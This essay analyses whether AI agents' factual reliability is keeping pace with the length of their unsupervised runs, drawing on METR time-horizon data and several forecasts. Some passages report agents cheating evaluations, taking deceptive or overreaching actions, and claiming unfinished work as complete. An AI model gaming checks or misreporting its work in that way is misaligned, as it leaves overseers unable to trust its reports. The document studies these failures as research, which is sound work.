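# Will the factual reliability of AI keep pace with its growing autonomy?

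## What it would mean for reliability to keep pace

An AI agent is a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to produce more of it) that works towards a goal by using tools, such as a web browser, a folder of files or an email account, and reading the results. When someone asks a chatbot a question, that person reads the answer, so at least one person sees a false answer before it can have any effect. An agent acts on its own answers. It searches, reads the results, decides what they mean, writes something down and continues, sometimes for hundreds of actions.

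A step is one action and the reasoning behind it. An unsupervised run is a sequence of steps that no person checks before they take effect. Language models sometimes present false statements as true. Most of the literature calls this hallucination, but "factual error" is plainer. Any step in a run can contain a factual error or depend on one. A system's factual reliability is how rarely it states or acts on something false without signalling doubt.

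Whether reliability keeps pace with autonomy depends on how fast unsupervised runs are getting longer and how fast the errors in them are becoming rarer or easier to catch. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, uses its title phrase for the shortfall between a model's skill at single steps and the long tasks that a system built on it can be trusted to complete. The survey also distinguishes the model from its harness, the software that runs the tools, stores notes and retries failed actions, and reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. The error rate therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and can be changed without replacing the model.

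### A report with the wrong year in it

Suppose a haulage firm must send a regulator a yearly report on its lorries' emissions, and hands the whole job to an agent. The agent looks up the rules, works out which twelve months the report must cover, and copies the litres of diesel from the fuel invoices. It finds the official factor for converting litres of diesel into tonnes of carbon dioxide, calculates the total, and compares it with last year's. Then it writes two pages of text, uploads them to the regulator's website, and tells the manager that the report has been submitted. Suppose the whole job takes about 200 steps.

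At step four the agent takes the reporting year to be the calendar year, but the regulator's year runs from April to March. Even if the agent then finds every invoice for its twelve months, copies each figure correctly and adds them without error, the total will cover the wrong period. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measure the accuracy of steps and tasks separately. They count a step as accurate if it correctly updates the model's previous state, even if that state was already wrong, and a task as accurate only if it contains no mistakes. By these definitions, the haulage firm's agent would get 199 of 200 steps right and fail the task.

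The wrong year is an error about the world. The agent could also have made an error about a source, such as miscopying the diesel conversion factor from the regulator's guidance or citing a paragraph that the guidance does not contain. Or it could have made an error about its own work, such as telling the manager that it went through all 48 invoices when it opened 41, or that it had submitted the report when the website rejected the upload. Chen and colleagues list reporting unfinished work as complete among the typical failures of agents on long tasks.

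Each of these errors needs a different check. Anyone who knows the rules can spot the wrong year. Catching the misquoted factor requires a person or program to compare it with the guidance. Expertise and the documents don't help much with the unopened invoices, because only the log of the agent's actions shows what it opened. An error about the agent's own work can also prevent the other checks, because a manager who reads that the agent has gone through every invoice has a reason not to look.

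The per-step error rate is the chance that a given step is wrong. It includes errors that involve no false statement, such as a bug in a script or a badly chosen layout. Factual errors deserve separate attention because they tend to go unnoticed. A script with a typing mistake usually stops with an error message, whereas a report with the wrong year uploads normally. At step four, the agent could have written that it could not establish the reporting year, and asked for it. Such an abstention interrupts the firm but is not a factual error.

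### The arithmetic of a run without mistakes

Let p be the chance that a single step is right. Assume that p stays the same throughout, that the steps succeed or fail independently of one another, and that nothing ever repairs a mistake. The chance of getting through n steps without an error is then p multiplied by itself n times:

$$P(\text{success over } n \text{ steps}) = p^n$$

A firm deciding how much to delegate wants this the other way round: how long can a run be before the chance of success drops to some level s? Setting $p^n = s$ and taking logarithms of both sides gives $n \ln p = \ln s$, and so

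$$H_s = \frac{\ln(s)}{\ln(p)}$$

which is Proposition 1 of Sinha and colleagues. For an agent that is right 99 times in 100, ln(0.5)/ln(0.99) comes to 69, so it has an even chance of completing 69 steps. A firm that wants an 80% chance has to stop at 22. The emissions report, at 200 steps, would come out clean about 13% of the time.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
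|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Cutting the error rate tenfold makes the run ten times as long. But requiring a 99% chance of success instead of an even chance shortens the run by a factor of 69, which cancels nearly two tenfold cuts in the error rate. Most published measurements use the less demanding success rates. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, reports an agent's time horizon, the length of task at which a fitted curve predicts that the agent will succeed with a stated probability. Task length is the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives figures for 50% and 80%, but not for 99%, because measuring that would take many more tasks, and very short ones, and the results would be much more sensitive to broken tasks. METR expects the trend at higher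 reliability to look similar, since the 50% and 80% trends do. That is a reasonable guess, but any figure for the reliability most people would want before they stopped checking is still an extrapolation.

When p is close to 1, the number of steps an agent has an even chance of completing is about ln 2/(1 − p), or 0.69 divided by the error rate. The benefit of a small gain in accuracy therefore depends heavily on the starting point. An extra tenth of a percentage point adds about 8 steps for an agent at 99% and nearly 350 for one at 99.8%. Sinha and colleagues are optimistic because halving the remaining error doubles the length of the run. The run can keep doubling while the absolute gains in accuracy shrink, though a benchmark of short questions will seem to show stagnation. Yann LeCun, a prominent machine-learning researcher, had drawn a pessimistic conclusion from similar assumptions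 in a 2023 slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" (autoregressive models write one piece of text after another, each conditioned on what came before). Which view is right depends on how fast 1 − p shrinks, and that has to be determined empirically.

The assumptions are also false in general, and Sinha and colleagues offer the formula as an illustration. An agent that rereads its spreadsheet and fixes a wrong total will do better than $p^n$, and one whose early mistakes lead to later ones will do worse, as Sinha and colleagues found in models that answer without reasoning first.

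### Counting the errors that get through

$p^n$ treats every mistake as fatal. A misspelt street name sinks the emissions report as surely as the wrong year does. It also has no place for anything that catches mistakes. A more general measure allows for both. Write e for the per-step error rate (the same thing as 1 − p) and d for the share of errors that something catches and corrects before they take effect:

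$$\text{expected undetected errors} = n \times e \times (1 - d)$$

A verifier is anything that checks an agent's work for errors: a test, a proof checker, a search for the cited sources, another model, or a person at the end of the run. Alarms that nobody acts on or corrections that arrive after the regulator has the file don't count towards d.

In the 200-step example, an error rate of 1% produces two errors per run on average. If a verifier catches 80% of them, 0.4 remain, so a firm filing a hundred such reports would send out about 40 undetected errors. If errors are independent, about 67 of the reports would contain none. Because the number of undetected errors is proportional to both e and 1 − d, halving either one halves that number. Raising the verifier's catch rate from 80% to 90%, or from 98% to 99%, therefore has the same effect as halving the model's error rate.

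This average holds even if the errors aren't independent, provided that e and d are true averages over runs of the length in question. Expected counts add either way. Dependence changes how the errors are spread across reports. The same 40 errors could fall one each in 40 reports or ten each in four, and a firm might reasonably prefer the second, since 96 of its reports would then be free of errors.

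The wrong year corrupts dozens of later figures, but the simplest rule is to count it once, at the step where it entered. A wrong year and a wrong postcode then count equally until somebody weights each error by the harm it does. The size of a step is also partly arbitrary, but if an engineer splits every step in two and the agent still makes the same mistakes, n doubles, e halves, and their product stays the same.

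The count of undetected errors also applies to work whose steps don't depend on one another. METR does not treat a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row as a thousand-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel. A mistake in one problem doesn't affect the other 999, so $p^n$ greatly understates the reliability of the batch. The number of undetected wrong answers is the same whether or not the problems depend on one another.

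### The pace required

The 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, according to Dror Poleg's chart of METR's results. That is about a sevenfold increase each year. If unsupervised runs lengthen at the same rate, e × (1 − d) has to fall about sevenfold a year to keep the number of undetected errors per run constant.

For the haulage firm, this would mean that next year's job has 1,400 steps, perhaps because the agent also handles the tax return and the insurance. With the old error rate and verifier, undetected errors would rise from 0.4 to 2.8 per run, and only about 6 runs in 100 would contain none. Getting back to 0.4 would require one undetected error in 3,500 steps instead of one in 500. The firm could achieve this with a model that cuts the error rate from 1% to 0.14%, a verifier that catches 97% of errors instead of 80%, or smaller improvements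 to both, such as an error rate of 0.38% and a verifier that catches 92.5%. The year after that, the run would have 9,800 steps, and staying at 0.4 would require one undetected error in 24,500.

The figure of seven is sensitive to the doubling time. METR (2026) estimated the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, with an interval from 107 to 161. A doubling time of 107 days would require a fall of nearly elevenfold, and one of 161 days would require a fall of a little under fivefold.

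A bigger weakness is that the calculation uses human task time as a proxy for the number of steps, and the two are only loosely related. Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of decisions or actions it requires in sequence, whereas METR's time horizon describes an agent and is measured in human working time. METR states explicitly that its figure expresses the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write a program in one go, and they have less to look up. A job that takes a person seven times as long may therefore take an agent fewer than seven times as many steps, which would make the requirement less strict. But a step that produces a whole program has more room for a mistake than a step that produces one line, so e may not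 stay constant while n grows slowly.

Difficulty also rises unevenly with the time a task takes a person. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore doesn't reliably contain ten times as many chances to go wrong, so "sevenfold a year" is best read as a rough scale for the problem.

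### Three standards

Taking the required pace from the time horizon is somewhat circular, because a horizon lengthens only when agents fail less often per unit of task. By the formula ln 2/(1 − p), a horizon seven times as long means that the failure rate has already fallen to about a seventh. So on the tasks that METR scores, agents have been meeting the sevenfold requirement all along, more or less by definition. Whether that counts as reliability keeping pace depends on what one wants to hold constant.

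One possible standard is that agents maintain the same success rate as their longest tasks get longer. If an agent succeeded half the time on two-hour tasks last year and succeeds half the time on fourteen-hour tasks now, its reliability has kept pace by this standard. This is a natural way to measure capability but a weak basis for deciding what to leave unchecked. Half is a low bar, although a 50% horizon doesn't mean the agent has even odds on every task. METR looked at tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours with an agent running GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025 with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. The agent succeeded every time on around a third of them, failed every time on another third, and varied on the rest, so a user who learned which tasks were which could do much better than 50%. A more serious problem is that success here means an automatic scorer accepted the result, and a run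 that passes its tests can still contain a false statement. METR reports that performance drops substantially when the scoring is holistic instead.

The formula with d in it is based on keeping undetected errors per run constant. Undetected errors can rise or fall independently of the success rate, because the agent or a verifier flags some failed runs while others look finished, and the ones that look finished are more dangerous. Two agents might each fail half their longest tasks and so have identical time horizons. If 90% of the first agent's failures are detected but only 10% of the second's, the first will have 5 undetected failures per 100 of these runs and the second will have 45.

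The most demanding candidate is constant total harm as use grows. Someone who receives one report cares about the errors in that report. A regulator who receives all of them cares about the sum, and the sum also depends on the number of runs and on what each error costs:

$$\text{total harm} = R \times n \times e \times (1 - d) \times c$$

where R is the number of runs and c the average cost of an undetected error. If R triples in a year while runs grow sevenfold longer, e × (1 − d) has to fall by a factor of 21 to keep the total level.

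Reliability can appear to hold steady, improve or worsen on the same record, depending on the measure. Suppose that in one year a group of firms gives its agents 100 runs of the longest length they attempt. Fifty succeed, verifiers catch 40 of the failures, and 10 go through with one undetected error each. The next year there are 300 runs, each seven times as long. Half succeed again, verifiers catch 135 of the 150 failures, and 15 go through, again with one undetected error each. Success on the longest tasks has held steady at 50%, and undetected errors per run have halved, from 0.10 to 0.05. But the total number of undetected errors has risen by half, and so has the total harm if each error does as much harm as before.

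The harm from each error may well change, because it depends on what people allow agents to do. Sinha and colleagues point out that self-correction is most promising where mistakes are acceptable and easy to undo. A wrong year in a draft return can sit in a folder until somebody notices, and correcting it takes an afternoon. If the firm lets the agent file returns, the same mistake sends a false return to the regulator, even though the error rate hasn't changed.

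## Three forecasts and the case for each

Some people expect undetected errors to become rarer as fast as unsupervised runs get longer. Others expect agents to be given longer jobs well before they are reliable enough to do them. A third group expects the first outcome in some kinds of work and the second in others, depending on how easily someone can check the result. Most of them were writing about capability, benchmarks or training, and hardly any addressed this exact question. Some of their arguments apply to reliability better than others.

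### Reliability will keep pace

The optimistic case starts from the arithmetic of long runs, in which halving the per-step error rate doubles the length of the run. An experiment by Sinha and colleagues supports it. They gave language models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. The task needs no outside knowledge or planning. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, so a single-step test would have shown little difference between them. But the larger models kept the total correct for many more turns. If that holds generally, reliability has been improving in a way that most benchmarks don't measure.

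METR expects time horizons at higher reliability to follow much the same trend as the 50% horizon. If so, agents will become dependable mostly with time. Under the simple formula, the 50% horizon is 69 times as long as the 99% horizon. Six doublings would nearly close that gap, and at METR's estimate of 131 days per doubling, they would take a little over two years. If today's best agent finishes a job half the time, an agent in early 2029 would then finish it 99 times in 100.

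The weak point is the factor of 69, which depends on failures being random. GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon. Making fewer random errors won't help an agent finish a task that requires an ability it lacks, so the wait could be much longer than two years.

Falling prices could also help cut undetected errors by making more checking affordable. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the price of a fixed level of benchmark performance may be falling by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year. It also cites a second team's measure of the cost of getting a correct answer, which fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of maths problems and 3.23-fold on another.

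If a verifier catches half of the errors in a run, one check leaves half of them and three independent checks leave an eighth. Even at the slowest of those rates, a 3.23-fold fall in price, a firm whose checking budget grows with the length of its runs could buy three checks next year for what one costs now. A firm with a fixed budget per job could buy fewer, because a run seven times as long contains seven times as much to check. It could not afford one full check of the longer run if the price fell 3.23-fold, but it could afford three if the price fell 24.5-fold.

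All of this depends on the checks being independent. If a model mistakes the regulator's year for the calendar year, ten copies of it will all make the same mistake and approve the haulage firm's report.

Optimists can also point to the record of past forecasts about AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of them. Superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters expected the 80% horizon on METR's tasks to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and agents reached that level in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open maths problem like those of the Millennium Prize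 was about 2054. According to Todd, an AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

Even people in the field who tried to correct for this bias forecast too little progress. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR revisits a forecast from 14 January that the 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By February, after the release of one new model, Cotra thought more than 100 hours was more likely. The measurement that prompted this change was imprecise, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

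Some forecasts have been close. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers in a survey with what happened by the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the forecast was 60% and the best score was 72.6%. The one large miss was on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. So a well-informed group can get a single year about right, and its errors have tended to be underestimates.

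All of those forecasts concern what AI can do. Forecasts of how soon it would stop stating falsehoods have instead been too optimistic. In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection AI, predicted that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Crovitz's *AI gets accurate* recounts that Gary Marcus, a scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, offered to bet $25,000 against the prediction, and then reported that Suleyman's definition of "largely eliminated" let a model be wrong 20% of the time. That standard is lax for a chatbot and much too lax for an agent working unsupervised. An agent that gets 20% of its steps wrong has only about an even chance of completing three steps without an error.

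Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar prediction in Delhi that same month (O'Brien, 2023, *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. ‘hallucinations’ will ...*). He thought the problem would be in a "much, much better place" in a year and a half or two years, and that people would no longer be talking about it. Crovitz, who helps run NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, expected 2024 to be the year when models began to stop making things up. In April 2024 a former Google researcher predicted that the problem would be solvable within a year (*AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says*, Fortune, 2024).

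All of those dates have passed. Suleyman's prediction is hard to score because a model's error rate depends on what people ask it, and Altman's "much better place" is vague enough to count as true. But people are still talking about hallucination. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic study of over 80,000 people in which unreliability, including hallucination and the burden of checking for it, was the most common concern about AI.

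Some of the difference may arise because company heads, who had products to sell, made the best-known predictions about hallucination. Todd's rule of thumb is that what such people promise in six months arrives in six to 18. Applied to Altman's two years, the rule gives a date between mid-2025 and mid-2029, which would make the optimists right about the outcome but late. Alternatively, it may be that capability and factual reliability are different things, and that a good record of forecasting capability is little guide to forecasting reliability.

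### Reliability will fall behind

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, answered the 2023 optimists in the same article by O'Brien, saying, "This isn't fixable." She reasoned that a language model only produces plausible strings of words, so any true ones are true by chance. That claim now looks wrong, because a model has solved a famous open problem in mathematics, which doesn't happen by chance. But her second point doesn't depend on the first. She said that developers can tune models to be right more often, and that the remaining failures will probably be obscure ones, which a reader is less likely to notice.

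This is a serious worry for anyone who relies on checking. Suppose a new model cuts the haulage agent's error rate from 1% to 0.2%, but the remaining errors are subtler and the verifier catches only 50% of them, down from 80%. Undetected errors per step fall from 0.2% to 0.1%, so the regulator sees only a twofold improvement even though the model makes one-fifth as many errors.

The best-known argument for pessimism comes from Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun presented it at a debate that the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness held on 24 March 2023, under the title *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?* A year later LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, fitted it on one slide. The slide pictures every text that a model could write as a tree, which branches at each token (a word or piece of a word).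 The correct answers form a smaller tree inside the large one. Spelled out, the premises are these:

1. The model writes one token after another, and each new token builds on the ones already there.
2. Every token carries some probability e of taking the text outside the tree of correct answers.
3. That probability is the same at every token and doesn't depend on whether earlier tokens were right.
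4. Once the text has left the tree of correct answers, nothing brings it back.

An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, the same formula as for a run without mistakes, but with tokens instead of steps. LeCun also claims that training can reduce e but not to zero, so models of this kind "cannot be made factual", and the problem can't be fixed without a major redesign.

In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra but questions the premises, especially the assumption that a model cannot recover from an error.

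To see how much depends on it, suppose that a model which has gone wrong gets back on track with probability r at each step. Miranda proposes a model of this type, with two states, on track and off track. Starting on track, the chance of being on track after n steps is

$$P_n = \frac{r}{e+r} + \frac{e}{e+r}\,(1-e-r)^n$$

The last term shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer, so the chance settles at r/(e + r). With an error rate of 1% and no recovery, a run of 200 steps ends on track 13% of the time. If the model recovers with probability 20% per step, the figure is 95%, and it stays at 95% for a run of 2,000 or 20,000 steps. Even a recovery rate of 1% keeps the chance above half. One way to get recovery is to attach a strict verifier, such as the proof checker for the language Lean. When it rejects an invalid step, the system backs up and tries again. Miranda treats it as an open, testable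 question whether real systems fit this curve better than LeCun's.

Models can also recover from errors without outside help. In *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a 2023 discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter pointed out that a model reasoning in writing can give a wrong answer and later correct it. The probability of error then rises and falls within one text, which contradicts LeCun's premises.

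Later models have made this objection much stronger. Sinha and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could not complete four steps of their adding task in one go. R1, the version of the same model that reasons before answering, completed more than 100, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100. A model that never corrected its errors would need an error rate below about one in 3,000 steps to have an even chance of completing 2,100. Both R1 and GPT-5 still write one token after another, so their improvement did not come from the redesign that LeCun had in mind.

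The assumption that errors occur at a constant, independent rate is also false, but that doesn't only help the optimists' case. LeCun acknowledged in a 2024 interview that independence is a strong assumption, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025). In models that answer without reasoning, early mistakes make later ones more likely, which is worse than LeCun assumed. Sinha and colleagues did not see this effect in reasoning models.

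A more careful defender of LeCun in the LessWrong discussion argued instead from how models learn. A model that learns by imitating finished human text sees few examples of how to recover from the mistakes that models make. After one mistake, it is in a situation unlike those it was trained on, so further mistakes become more likely. The defender therefore predicted that models would do worst where people don't show their thinking in public. A model might write forum posts indefinitely but would have much more trouble with scientific papers.

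That was a good argument about models trained by imitation. Developers have since added much more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, including the failed ones. Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, a field whose published papers leave out most of the thinking. LeCun's Harvard slides also said these models were not good for planning, mathematics or using tools such as search engines and calculators. Agents now do all three routinely. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that in September 2025 he again told an audience that such models cannot be made factual.

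A modest part of LeCun's argument survives. Nobody has reduced e to zero, and recovery only helps if it comes before the mistake takes effect. An agent that realises at step 150 that it used the wrong year can still fix the report if it is a draft, but is too late if it filed the report at step 140.

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton give a different reason to expect a gap, and the problems with LeCun's argument don't affect it. They start from the observation that an average success rate doesn't show how an agent fails. Suppose two agents each finish half of their tasks, so they tie on a benchmark that reports average success. One always succeeds on the same half, so a firm can learn which tasks those are and delegate them. The other succeeds on any given task about half the time, so the firm can't safely delegate any of them.

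Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and the car industry have long judged systems on more than average performance, and Rabanser and colleagues take four properties from them:

- consistency, whether the system does the same thing when it repeats a task;
- robustness, whether it copes when a tool fails or somebody rephrases the request;
- predictability, whether its stated confidence gives warning of failure;
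- safety, whether the damage stays small when it does fail.

Those industries have far stricter requirements than any in AI. The US aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Rabanser and colleagues argue that improving capability does not automatically improve the four properties, because all four can vary while the success rate stays the same. They tested 15 models released over 24 months and found only small gains in reliability, alongside much larger gains in accuracy.

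Cotra's evidence for fast progress also shows the difference between what a model can do and what it does reliably. METR ran the new model, Claude Opus 4.6, six times on each of the 19 software tasks in its suite that it estimated would take a person more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least once but only four every time. The count of 14 is useful for judging what is now possible, but someone deciding what to leave unchecked will look at the four.

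The Princeton argument shows that capability and consistency can diverge, but not that the gap will last. An agent that succeeds on 99.9% of all its runs can't be very inconsistent, because so few of them fail. Sufficient capability therefore eventually brings consistency. The argument is strongest in the long middle period, when agents succeed often enough for people to start delegating to them but fail often enough for it to matter. Even sufficient capability doesn't guarantee predictability, however. If an agent fails once in a thousand runs and reports complete confidence every time, its reports give no clue about which run to check.

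### It depends on how cheaply people can check the work

Some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve, which Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, calls asymmetry of verification. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but very little time to check. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether the site works. Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, are about as hard to verify as to solve. Some are harder to verify. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and a diet of bison and broccoli can be proposed in one sentence but takes years to test for health benefits.

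Wei, an AI researcher, cares about this because of how reinforcement learning works. A model attempts a task many times, a scorer rates each attempt, and a training algorithm makes the model more likely to do what it did in the high-scoring attempts. This requires an enormous number of scores. A program that runs software tests can supply that many, but a lawyer who needs an afternoon to read one contract is too slow.

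Wei turns this into what he calls verifier's law: how easily people can train AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He names five properties that make a task suitable:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- a check takes seconds;
- many checks can run at once;
- the score tracks the real quality of the solution closely;
- the scorer can rank solutions by degree, and not only pass or fail them.

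Factual accuracy in a long document does well on the first of these and badly on the next. There is a right answer to which twelve months the emissions report must cover, and to whether the regulator's guidance contains the paragraph the agent cites. But somebody has to look up each claim, and a long report may contain hundreds. A scorer that judges only whether the text sounds right will be fast, but its scores won't track accuracy, and a model trained on them will learn to write text that sounds right whether or not it is true.

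The boundary isn't fixed, since people can make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance. Wei's examples are an answer key for a maths competition and a good set of test cases for a program. The haulage firm could pay someone to write a program that compares every figure in the report with the fuel invoices, and then check the figures in each later report in seconds. A program that checks the two pages of text would be much harder to write.

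This view predicts a wide split between kinds of work because easy checking also helps in two ways. It lets developers train the error rate e down, and it lets users catch a larger share d of the remaining errors. Suppose two kinds of work both start with an error rate of 1% and a verifier that catches half the errors. In the one that is easy to check, a year of training lowers the error rate to 0.2% and better tests catch 95% of errors, so undetected errors per step fall fiftyfold. In the other, general improvement in the model halves the error rate and the catch rate stays the same, so undetected errors per step fall by half. If runs grow sevenfold in that year, reliability easily keeps pace in the first kind of work and falls well behind in the second.

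The best evidence for such a split comes from METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarises an assessment of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR found that when progress is easy to verify, agents complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, such as rewriting an existing program, finding security flaws, and making code run faster. In the MirrorCode benchmark, agents recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code, and they now succeed on cases that would take a person weeks. The agents were significantly weaker at tasks that require strategic judgment, stealth, or predicting what an adversary will do.

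This is close to what we would expect from Wei's argument, though METR did not set out to compare tasks that are easy to check with tasks that are hard to check. Strategic judgment is slow to score, because it may take months to learn whether a decision was good. But it also draws on context that is rarely written down, and companies have put far more effort into training models to write software than to outwit opponents. Any of these could explain some of the weakness.

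The forecasting record also fits this view. The tasks on which forecasters most underestimated progress were usually ones where a program could mark the answer. Todd expected a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more bullish than most, and models reached 94% by September. Wei predicted in 2025 that any solvable problem with all five properties would be solved within a few years, and that prediction looks better every month. Marcus had some reason to doubt Suleyman on hallucination, but he also dismissed as "pure fantasy" a July 2025 forecast about AI's progress in mathematics by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, who turned out to be right. A sceptic who had asked how easily people could check the answer in each case would have done better on both forecasts. Most forecasters expected little effect on national output and employment by now, and Todd judges that they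 were correct. This is weak support at best, because the economy responds slowly for many other reasons.

Even where work is easy to check, agents can pass the check without doing the work. METR also found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. In some apparently successful runs on long tasks, the agent had cheated the evaluation. METR's finding that agents do substantially worse under holistic scoring than under automatic scoring suggests that passing a test often doesn't mean the work was done properly. Fewer tasks can therefore be checked both quickly and properly than the speed of the tests would suggest.

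This view also leaves open whether the optimists or the pessimists will be right in the long run. If models become able to compare every claim in a report with its source quickly and accurately, much of what now takes a lot of work to check will become easy to check, and the optimists will be right about most office work. But these checks will be of little use if the checking models miss the same errors as the models that write the reports.

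### Where the forecasts part

- How fast are unsupervised runs really lengthening, given that a slower rise would let even modest gains in accuracy keep up?
- Are models stating fewer falsehoods when nobody has an answer key, or mainly getting better at questions that a program can mark?
- Over a long task, do agents find and repair their own mistakes before the mistakes take effect, or do they build on them?
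- Does dependability arrive with capability after a delay, or do developers have to work for it separately?
- As errors become rarer and subtler, can verifiers still catch them at a price that people will pay?

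## How fast unsupervised work is growing

The number of unchecked steps depends on how much work people let agents do alone, which can grow at a different speed from what agents are capable of. The haulage firm might have an agent that can prepare the emissions report unaided and still ask a clerk to read every figure. Or it might hand over a job well beyond the agent's ability because the last ten jobs went smoothly. METR's time horizon measures only capability, and most of the figures on delegation come from the companies that sell the agents.

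### How METR measures what agents can do alone

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon at METR, using a suite of 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR later enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. Each task is self-contained and has clear instructions, and a program can score the result.

METR first works out how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the task as quickly as they can, with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours, while an ordinary average would give two and a half. For some tasks, METR has no reliable timings and uses an expert's estimate.

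METR then picks a harness for the model, using a small set of practice tasks, and makes six independent runs at every test task. Software and human reviewers look through the runs for cheating, which normally counts as failure. Finally METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve on which the chance of success falls as the human time t rises. If H is the 50% horizon, the curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/H)^{\beta}}$$

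where β sets how steeply success falls. At t = H the chance is one half. At 80% the odds of success are four to one, which puts the 80% horizon at

$$H_{80} = \frac{H}{4^{1/\beta}}$$

The 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, was 289 minutes at 50% success. At 80% it was only 27 minutes, The Decoder reported. The ratio is nearly 11, while a constant error rate per step would give a ratio of 3. Extending the same curve to 99% gives a horizon of about seven seconds. That figure is unreliable because researchers dispute the shape of the curve and METR has no data to support a 99% estimate. Still, it suggests that the gap between the 50% and 99% horizons could easily be eleven doublings rather than the six that optimists assume.

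### The readings and the doubling time

| Model | METR suite | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 228 tasks | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 170 tasks | 2 h 42 min | 1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 228 tasks | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 228 tasks | about 12 h | 5.3 h to 66 h |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating scored as failure | 228 tasks | 11.3 h | 5 h to 40 h |
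| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating runs discarded | 228 tasks | 71 h | 13 h to 11,400 h |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating scored as success | 228 tasks | over 270 h | none given |

The figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 come from METR's enlarged suite and predate a March 2026 correction to its calculations. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seems to trail GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, because METR measured it on the older suite, where GPT-5 scored 2 hours 18 minutes. Cotra gave the Opus 4.6 figure in Planned Obsolescence. Its interval overlaps heavily with that of Opus 4.5, so these two readings alone could not establish an improvement. The evidence for rapid growth comes from the whole series of models. By Todd's count, the best horizon at 80% success reached three hours in April 2026.

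The measured growth rate depends on the starting year and the tasks used. Since 2019, the 50% horizon has doubled about every 196 days, or grown 3.6-fold a year. For models released since 2023, METR estimated a doubling time of 165 days with its old task suite and 131 days with the new one. For models released since 2024, the new suite gives 89 days, or about seventeenfold growth a year. METR attributed the difference between suites to a slightly different spread of difficulty in the new tasks. With the new suite, estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose, and both changes make the measured growth faster.

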